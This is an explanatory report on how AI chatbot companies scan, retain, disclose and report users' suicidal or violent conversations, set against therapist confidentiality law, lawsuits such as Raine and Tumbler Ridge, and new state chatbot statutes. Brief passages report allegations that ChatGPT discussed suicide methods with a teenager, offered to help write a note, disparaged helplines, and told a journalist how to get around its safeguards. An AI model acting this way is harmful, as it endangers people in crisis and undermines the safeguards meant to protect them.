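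### What governments can ask for

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. The figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page add up to 794 for January to June 2026. The number rose elevenfold in a year and a half, but it is still tiny compared with a billion users.

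OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives investigators the content of conversations. According to Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, xAI is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Pfefferkorn argues that both a user's messages and the chatbot's answers count as content under US law, which defines the term to include information about the meaning of a communication. A suicide-risk score arguably fits that definition. But because the company wrote the score, not the user, an investigator might try to get it as an ordinary account record, with less than a warrant.

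Police can sometimes get chats without going to the company. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that chats often reach criminal cases because people agree to let officers search their phones. Officers can then read any chat the user hasn't deleted. Deleting chats doesn't fully protect users either, because the authorities can ask a company to preserve an account's data. Christakis notes that such requests override both the delete button and temporary chats.

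Warrants usually name a suspect, but in 2025 an American court issued one that told OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT account from what its user had typed. An undercover agent had been chatting online with the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. OpenAI responded to the warrant with a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because the text was distinctive enough to point to one person and the agent had good evidence against that person.

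The worry is about a looser version, which Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse prompt warrant", that would let investigators identify everyone who had typed a given phrase. Investigators have already used warrants of this type to get Google searches and location histories. Requests for everyone who was near a given place grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until the company changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

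Suppose the police find an anonymous suicide note and want to know who asked a chatbot to help write it. Finding that person might save a life, but a warrant for one common sentence from the note would also identify other suicidal people, novelists and grieving relatives. Police could also seek a warrant for everyone in a city with a suicide flag, without quoting any text. OpenAI's policy should block both warrants, because it requires requests to identify accounts "unambiguously". But that is a company policy, not a law, and the 2025 warrant showed that OpenAI can find an account from the text of a conversation. Before the Supreme Court heard Chatrie, a case about warrants for location data, Pfefferkorn doubted that either ruling would settle the matter for chatbots.

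### Leaks

Anything a company stores can also leak or be stolen. Christakis describes chatbot incidents including databases left open to the internet, sharing features that exposed conversations, tracking software that passed data on, and stolen login details. Flags would make stolen logs easier to exploit, because an attacker could use them to find sensitive conversations without searching the full set. A person whose suicide flag leaked could not change it as they would a stolen password.

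These losses have one cause, which is central to Christakis's study. The features that make a chatbot more useful, such as memory and saved history, also create the record that a company can pass to the police, a court can demand and a thief can steal. Laws that require companies to report breaches don't reduce the amount of data that can be stolen.

### Why a company might need the record

Companies have good reasons to keep some data, since a system that deleted everything overnight could not detect a slow change such as mania. Anthropic argues similarly that some misuse attacks appear only when its classifiers analyse many requests together. It says that by default its staff cannot read the conversations it retains for this purpose, that only approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that it logs every access in a form nobody can secretly alter.

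Users also need records to appeal. Someone OpenAI has banned over a short story can hardly prove it was fiction if the company has deleted it. Measuring a classifier's mistakes also requires conversations to check it against. The best published evidence on missed crises, the audit of Ash, relied on 20,000 stored conversations.

Each purpose for keeping records calls for a different kind. Detecting a change over weeks takes a few weeks of history or a short note. An appeal needs the full text, but only until the deadline to appeal, and an audit can use a sample from people who agreed to it. None of these purposes requires keeping a named person's score for years after the text is deleted, since nobody can appeal or audit a score without the text it was based on. Anthropic might want old scores to recognise repeat offenders, which is a fair reason to keep them in cases of extortion or weapons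 research but a poor one in cases of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI has shown that a company can detect patterns without giving staff access to what people write. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for business customers that looks for signs of misuse across many interactions. The customer holds either the content or the only keys to it, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a problem. Customers can choose to share the evidence if they want to appeal. In August OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, and its announcement doesn't extend the system to people who use ChatGPT at home. The report of category and severity would also be a flag, so OpenAI would still have to decide how long to keep it.

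The best argument for long retention is that people who have been harmed, or their families, may need the records. Sophie Rottenberg's family learned what she had told ChatGPT only because the log still existed months after her death. The woman suing OpenAI over her stalker relies on the claim that the company had flagged his account. Users could keep copies of their own conversations, but they have no copy of the flags. If OpenAI erased the flags after 30 days, it would protect people it had wrongly labelled as suicidal but also destroy the evidence of what it knew about those who later died.

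## When must a therapist break confidence, and does that duty reach chatbot companies?

If a patient tells a psychotherapist, "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas," the therapist cannot repeat it to the patient's mother or employer without a good legal reason. OpenAI faces far fewer restrictions when a user sends it the same words. Therapists also have duties to act on what they hear. OpenAI says it has no such duties, and bereaved families have been challenging that claim in court since 2025.

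### What a therapist can keep secret

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment where they can. Without the patient's consent, they may disclose confidential information only if the law requires it, or permits it for a valid purpose such as protecting the patient or someone else from harm. The patient therefore learns early, from the person who will make the decision, what might lead to disclosure.

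HIPAA, the health privacy law, lets a provider disclose health information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. The provider may tell only someone who can reasonably do something about the threat, such as the police, a relative or the intended victim. HIPAA permits this disclosure but does not require it, and any duty to warn comes from state law.

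Privilege is a separate protection that keeps certain confidential communications out of court. The leading American case began in 1991, when Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen. She then had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. Allen's family sued Redmond and asked for the social worker's notes. She and the social worker refused to hand them over. The trial judge told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and she lost.

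In Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in confidence during diagnosis or treatment. The justices reasoned that many patients would not speak frankly if they expected a court to hear what they said, so the privilege would keep little evidence from courts. A footnote left room for exceptions, such as when only the therapist's disclosure could avert serious harm to the patient or someone else.

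None of these rules covers an ordinary conversation with a general chatbot. The ethics code applies to psychologists, HIPAA to health-care providers, insurers and the businesses that handle data for them, and the Jaffee privilege to licensed therapists who are diagnosing or treating a patient. HIPAA could apply if a hospital gave its patients a chatbot as part of their care, because the company would then be handling data for a provider.

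Judge Sidney Stein let newspapers' lawyers have 20 million ChatGPT conversations. He distinguished the users from people on a wiretapped phone call because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, the National Law Review reported. Patients also talk to therapists voluntarily, but they have a privilege because courts and legislatures decided that the relationship deserved one.

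### Sam Altman's case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants similar protection for conversations with AI. On a podcast in July 2025, he said many people, especially young ones, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach and should have the same privacy as with a real one. In an essay that September, he wrote that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this. He added that automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and staff might review the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life.

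The reasoning in Jaffee gives him some support. If people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will read what they write, the threat of a subpoena could stop them from confiding, just as it would stop a patient. They would lose any benefit of the conversation, and the courts would gain little evidence.

But therapists' confidentiality comes with obligations. UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes the lab's co-director, Ryan Calo, who points out that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt must warn them. Calo wonders whether the same should apply when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist, a question that companies raise when they ask for the same privilege.

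Justice Antonin Scalia raised a different objection in his Jaffee dissent. He noted that people have always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom can refuse to testify. A chatbot is closer to a bartender than to a social worker in that it has no licence to lose and no professional board overseeing it.

An AI privilege would also protect users less than Altman's comparison suggests. It would limit what courts can demand, but OpenAI could still scan conversations and refer people to the police. People who sue over harm to their mental health usually give up the privilege for evidence about that harm, so an AI privilege might not have helped the boy whose ChatGPT conversations entered the public record after he sued Meta and other companies.

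The privilege normally belongs to the patient, and after death to whoever manages the patient's estate. If chatbot users had the same privilege, Sophie Rottenberg's family could probably still have released her conversations, but the woman suing OpenAI over her stalker might not have been able to use the stalker's conversations.

### Tarasoff

The best-known limit on therapists' confidentiality comes from a California killing that *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) takes as its starting point. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, said in treatment that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided to have him confined and notified the campus police. Officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

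Her parents sued. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The defendants had argued that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The court answered that it expected only ordinary professional skill, not perfect foresight, and that these therapists had predicted the danger correctly.

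Tarasoff died even though the police had received a warning. A referral gives the police a chance to prevent an attack, but they may also misjudge the person.

In 1985, California's legislature narrowed the duty, making therapists liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. For an AI company, a duty based on what it should have determined would push it to search for danger. Limiting the duty to explicit threats would require much less interpretation of users' words.

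The California Supreme Court had already found no duty to warn in Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), because the threat was not against a known and identifiable person. A young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without naming one. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day.

By Lior's count, 29 states have a mandatory duty to warn or protect, so a therapist there who says nothing can be sued. Another 17 let a therapist disclose a threat but don't require it, and four recognise no such duty in any form. A therapist who moves to another state may therefore have to report a threat they could previously have kept to themselves.

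### Why suicide is different

These duties mostly concern danger to other people. Tammy Bellah died of an overdose in 1973 while she was a patient of the psychiatrist Daniel Greenson. Her parents argued that he had known she was suicidal and should have warned them. In Bellah v. Greenson (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend Tarasoff to a patient who is a danger only to herself. The court thought that the confidentiality treatment depends on should give way to prevent violence against others, but that the law should not force a psychiatrist to break it to prevent a suicide.

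In Bellah, the court accepted that a psychiatrist owes a suicidal patient ordinary professional care, and that a family may sue if the psychiatrist fails to take reasonable preventive steps. That duty requires competent treatment, which may or may not involve telling anyone.

In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a psychiatrist. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, had killed himself after talking to pastors at his church, who knew that he had attempted suicide before. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court worried that such a duty would be hard to limit, and that people in distress might avoid counselling for fear that what they said could lead to forced hospitalisation.

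A clinician whose patient mentions not being here at Christmas should therefore ask what the patient means and assess the risk. Depending on the answer, good care might mean more frequent appointments, a written crisis plan, or an agreement to remove pills or a gun from the home. The clinician may involve a relative if the danger is serious enough for the exceptions in HIPAA and the ethics code to apply. If the danger is immediate, the clinician can seek an involuntary hospital stay, which in California can begin with a hold of up to 72 hours.

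Some states require more. In New York, where Rottenberg lived, a 2013 law requires treating clinicians to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others. The report goes to a local mental health official, not to the family, mainly so that the state can check whether the person is legally allowed to have a gun.

It makes sense to treat suicide differently. Tarasoff did not know she was in danger, so a warning would have given her information she could use to protect herself. A suicidal patient already knows about the danger, and disclosure is meant to help the same person whose confidence it breaks. It defeats that purpose if it drives the patient out of treatment.

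### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for extending part of Tarasoff to companies that run chatbots. The companies sometimes have special knowledge of a serious threat and can act on it, which is also why the law imposes a duty on therapists. They could respond by restricting someone's access, notifying an emergency contact or, in extreme cases, alerting the authorities.

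Lior's shorter version of the argument, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, limits the duty to cases where software has flagged the user and a person has reviewed the behaviour. The duty could start with the most serious and credible threats. Courts could then ask the familiar negligence questions of what the company knew and whether it did enough, without first deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product.

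Lior thinks a duty to warn may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns someone breaks a confidence that the law otherwise protects. AI companies owe their users much weaker confidentiality, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. She acknowledges the irony that weak privacy protection, which many people criticise, would here help public safety.

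This describes the companies' legal position well, since a company under such a duty would seldom have another legal duty to stay silent. But weaker legal protection doesn't make the loss to users any smaller. A person who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die has revealed the same secret as someone who tells a therapist, and most users in the survey by Tran and colleagues considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. Therapists' duty to warn is an exception to a strong rule of confidentiality, but chatbot companies would have the duty without that rule.

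Another problem with the proposal is that violence is hard to predict. Lior concedes that this is true even for trained clinicians, and that the people who review flagged chats are not clinicians. Reviewers also can't ask about an ambiguous remark and watch the person's face as they answer, as a therapist can, so they can only read more of the log.

A small error rate matters more for a chatbot company than for a therapist, who has dozens of patients. If a company with 1.2 billion weekly users wrongly reported one in a million of them each week, it would report 1,200 harmless people a week. OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in three months, so a legal duty that made it even slightly quicker to report users could lead to many more wrongful reports than it can be making now.

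A company may also have good reason to over-report if it can lose a lawsuit for staying silent but faces no penalty for a mistaken report. Therapists are less free to protect themselves this way because a needless disclosure can breach their duty of confidentiality. Chatbot companies' weaker confidentiality obligations make Lior's duty easier to impose, but they also remove this restraint on overusing it. A law could restore some of that restraint by letting people sue over careless referrals.

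It is less clear how much the lack of a treatment relationship matters. People generally have no legal duty to protect others from someone else's violence. In Tarasoff, the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient, and in Nally, the court refused to impose a similar duty on pastors. On this reasoning, a company that has never agreed to treat anyone looks more like the pastors. But a company designs what its chatbot says and can cut off a user's access, and many of the families claim that the chatbot itself made things worse. A company can be responsible for harm its product causes even without a special relationship.

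If only human review triggers the duty, a company could escape it by employing fewer reviewers. Lior expects courts to reject "willful blindness" when there is clear evidence that serious harm can occur. That approach would deter a company from shutting down its monitoring just to avoid liability, but it would be harder to apply to a company that replaced reviewers with software and called this a privacy measure. The change might even be good for users since, for instance, no stranger has to read a violent conversation that ChatGPT ends automatically.

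The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas shows why it matters what triggers the duty. His father alleges that Google flagged Jonathan's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. Lior suggests that so many flags, together with what was known about earlier deaths, could support a claim that Google should have acted. But under the narrower version of the duty, the flags would matter only if a person had also reviewed them. "Sensitive content" could include sexual or romantic messages as well as talk of suicide, so we can't infer much about what Google knew from the number of flags alone.

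She is also open to extending the duty to self-harm, with warnings to relatives or the authorities depending on the user's age and circumstances. This would go further than Bellah, which did not require even a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents. A company that had never met the user would then have a stronger duty to warn the family than a psychiatrist treating the user. Her suggestion that adults name an emergency contact in advance, much as OpenAI's Trusted Contact now allows, avoids some of this problem.

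### Tumbler Ridge

The case behind much of this debate began in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged an account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, several people who reviewed the conversations urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided not to, and the company deactivated the account. OpenAI later said the conversations had not shown the immediate danger it then required for a referral.

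Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. The company also loosened its criteria for referrals.

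The case doesn't prove that the old criteria were too strict, even though reviewers recognised a danger in the conversations and asked for permission to report it, and eight people died. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report in June, eight months before the attack. OpenAI also hasn't published how many other accounts it banned for similar content, or how many of those users hurt anyone. If it banned thousands of such users and nearly all were harmless, a rule that required it to report Van Rootselaar would also have sent the police to many people who only wrote about violence.

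Public reports of the June conversations mention scenes of gun violence but no named target. If those reports are complete, even a therapist in California might have had no duty to warn anyone under Thompson. But the therapist could have continued treating the patient and asked about the fantasies at the next appointment. By closing the account, OpenAI ended the conversation in which it had noticed the danger.

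The case also gives companies more reason to fear missing an attack than making a mistaken referral. A missed attack leads to dozens of lawsuits and a public apology, while the one user frightened by a mistaken referral may never learn that the company was responsible.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, where it is based, accusing it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. In September, people who had witnessed the attack announced 30 more suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits because it withdrew from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School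 Shooting* reports.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It said the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment, schools and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If OpenAI wins on this point, a Canadian court could decide the question of duty, and Tarasoff would not bind it.

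OpenAI's main argument about duty became public on 7 December 2026. The company denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says the plaintiffs quoted the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

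These figures are OpenAI's own, and they may help it less than it hopes. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but a user who sets off 1,800 refusals is also giving the company repeated signs of trouble. A lot will depend on whether anyone at OpenAI saw those signs after June 2025, since the chatbot can refuse a request without any person knowing. Mother Jones has also reported that ChatGPT advised her how to get around its safeguards.

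The one significant ruling so far is on whether to seal the conversations. OpenAI wanted them sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when providers may disclose users' communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons. She allowed only narrow redactions, for guidance on making weapons and references to other people, and postponed a decision on the complete logs, Bot Mutiny reports.

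Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that it doesn't, but the finding leaves users unsure whether they can rely on one of the few federal laws that might protect their chats. She also said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If Van Rootselaar had told a psychotherapist the same things, the plaintiffs would first have had to overcome the psychotherapist-patient privilege.

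### Raine v. OpenAI and the suicide cases

The best-known case about suicide is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, defective product design and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege OpenAI had technology that could have blocked such conversations, but used it to stop requests for copyrighted material and not talk of self-harm.

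The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. If this is true, uncertainty about a single flag does not excuse the company, because one flagged message may well be a joke but hundreds from the same teenager over several months are much harder to dismiss. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards.

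Other families have brought similar claims. The plaintiffs' motion to combine the state cases described eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The table lists the plaintiffs' allegations and the judges' orders. It draws on Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), and on Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

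| Case | Allegation | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and the other state cases | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or deepened users' delusions | In January 2026 a judge had the courts handle 12 or 13 cases together (reports differ) |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT contributed to his suicide after he killed his mother | In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the suit while a related state case went ahead |
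| Jane Doe | ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions, and OpenAI failed to protect her | In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI knew of the danger and did not tell the police | In December 2026 a judge refused to seal most of the quoted conversations |

None of these orders decides whether OpenAI had a duty to tell anyone. The order in the stalker case came closest to requiring the company to protect a particular person, but it was temporary and covered only account access. OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

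An earlier case against another company, Character.AI, got somewhat further. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots, sued the company in Florida, mainly for releasing a dangerous product rather than for failing to report a user. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence. The judge decided only that the allegations would be enough if true, and the parties later agreed to settle, so no jury tested them.

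If courts hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say, the companies can improve the replies without having anyone read more conversations, but if courts hold them responsible for failing to tell a parent or the police, they will need more human review and more alerts. The Raines' complaint makes both arguments, so a verdict in their favour could lead OpenAI to respond in either way, depending on which argument persuaded the jury.

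## Which laws require scanning, and which restrict it?

Courts are still deciding whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning, but nearly a dozen US states have recent laws that require chatbot companies to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and connect the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line, according to Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. These laws generally require only that referral, and don't make companies alert the user's family. Other laws, some of which apply in the same states, restrict what a company may infer about a person's mental health and whom it may tell.

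### California's SB 243

One of the earliest of these laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who offers Californians a "companion chatbot platform". A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts simple voice assistants, video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, and bots used only for tasks such as customer service.

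SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT as well as apps sold as artificial friends, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. Eichen and Leong, in *Adam's Law* (2026), expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples in *AB 1988* (2026), its analysis of a later bill. The committee also reads SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot. That reading seems to rest on a plural in the definition, but California's codes usually treat a plural as including the singular, so a company would be unwise to rely on the committee's reading.

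The law bars operators from offering a companion chatbot to users without a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show them a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The law doesn't explicitly require companies to scan conversations, but a company can't show the notice at the right moment unless its software recognises when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

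From 1 July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. They must give the number of crisis notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports can't contain personal information, and the office will post data from them online. A rise in the number of notices could mean more distress, more users or a classifier with a lower threshold. The reports can't include the number of mistaken notices or of conversations that employees read, because the law limits them to a list of items that omits both.

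Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user whose crisis the software missed might have a claim, but a user who saw the notice by mistake would struggle to show a violation. This gives companies a reason to set a low threshold for flagging users, which does little harm if a flag leads only to a banner.

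SB 243 requires very little exposure of users' conversations. A company could comply by running a classifier, showing the notice, and counting it in an anonymous total, without recording who saw it. Nobody has to read the conversation or contact a relative or the police. The protocol also doesn't have to cover mania, psychosis, or threats to other people. Companies that do more for adults are following their own policies, so they can't justify human review by citing SB 243 alone.

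### New York, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut

New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. Detection is therefore an explicit duty, but the required response is again a notice referring the user to a crisis service.

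Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The table compares the four laws and also draws on Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

| | California SB 243 | New York | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
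|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the company must detect | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The same, plus eating disorders | The same, plus intent to self-harm |
| Annual report | To a state office, from July 2027 | None | On the company's website | On the company's website |
| Enforcement | Private suits | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Includes private suits | Includes private suits |

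State laws differ in what a company must detect, which affects how much of a conversation its software has to interpret. Washington counts eating disorders as self-harm, as LexBlog explains, so a classifier there has to assess talk about food, weight and exercise. Oregon's law includes intent, so software has to infer it from indirect signs, according to Hanson. Someone who writes "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas" hasn't expressed a wish to die, but might intend to. Classifiers do worst on indirect signs.

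Washington lets a company respond automatically or through a person, so human review is optional there too. Connecticut's SB 5 will require companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when they respond to suicidal users. Hanson doubts this phrase will be any easier to interpret than other states' requirement for "evidence-based" methods.

### AB 1988

California came closer to requiring a person to read the conversation. AB 1988, which Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced in February 2026, would have required companies to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate a desire or intent to harm oneself or someone else. Companies would have had to judge these statements in context, without relying on keywords alone.

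After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user and shown the 988 number. If the software detected another within 72 hours, the chatbot would have stopped replying until an employee or agent of the company had read the statement in context, decided what to do and recorded why. The company's policy could have included suspending the account or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but the bill didn't require either.

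Under the bill, a novelist who wrote two suicide scenes in three days could have lost access until a human reviewer had read them. A suicidal person would also have lost access during the review, for which the bill set no deadline. The bill didn't require training for reviewers either. The state board that licenses therapists supported the bill but asked for a training requirement.

An earlier draft of the bill would have exposed users much less. The struck-out passages in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a legislation-tracking page, show that the bill originally called for a 20-minute pause with no human review. The Assembly's amendments of 14 April replaced the timer with a human reviewer. The pause was mainly meant to interrupt the user's spiralling thoughts, and the timer would have done that without showing the conversation to anyone. But nobody would have checked whether the user was still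 in danger when the chatbot came back.

According to *Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a memo to the licensing board, the bill passed the Assembly but died in a Senate committee. The memo also describes SB 903, which was still before an Assembly committee in late July. SB 903 would have stopped psychotherapy providers from letting AI detect a client's mental or emotional state unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. California already requires companion chatbots to recognise suicidal ideation, but doesn't require a licensed professional to review or approve the result.

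### Adam's Law

California passed stronger rules for children in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives companies a choice, although the bill's authors described it in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* as requiring notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

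Under the final law, a company that determines a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar crisis line, in which case it need not tell anyone the child knows. An earlier version, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk.

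The company must tell a parent only later, if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves. Even then, it must do so only where practicable, and only if it hasn't already. This part of the law doesn't repeat the exception for notices that would put the child at risk. Suppose a 15-year-old has cut herself badly and told a chatbot that she did it because of her father's violence. The company could argue that notifying a parent safely isn't "practicable", but the legislature should have repeated the exception.

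The law also overrides ordinary deletion. Once a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows of a death or serious self-harm, it must keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. A teenager who regretted a conversation couldn't erase it until adulthood, or close to it, but bereaved parents could still find the record. A company that connects the child to 988 and never learns of any serious self-harm avoids both the parental notice and the three-year rule, so it has some reason to choose this more private response.

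Adam's Law requires companies to turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, but its definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". A company might therefore keep a note about a child's suicidal thoughts even when memory is off. This is reasonable if the note is accurate and soon deleted, but the definition sets no time limit.

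Protections meant for children also affect adults, because a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone those protections. In apps, it can mostly rely on an age bracket sent by the phone or app store. On the web, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow proposed state regulations that let them estimate age from a face scan, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. An adult who wants to confide in a chatbot without giving their name may find the identity check more off-putting than the scanning.

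### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge killings. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The protocol requirement is broader than SB 243's because it covers violence. The bill would also create a digital safety regulator, which the government expects will take 18 months to set up.

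The bill's effect on privacy will depend on the detailed rules, because a crisis protocol could range from showing a hotline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, wants companies to recognise suicidal users, point them to help and then end the conversation. Google's policy for Gemini was already similar in February 2026.

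Giving users a hotline number may not be enough if the chatbot also discourages them from calling it. Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, who died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT first directed Alice to seek help, but later echoed her dislike of helplines and said they could "feel downright dangerous".

Bill C-34 had not become law by the end of September. On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a separate one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

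### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US law against disclosing private messages. It prohibits companies that carry or store communications for the public from revealing the contents, except in listed circumstances. One exception allows a provider to give the government communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

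The exception covers suicide as well as violence. It permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and it applies only to communications related to the emergency, so a company couldn't use one suicidal message to justify sending the police an entire 1,800-page log.

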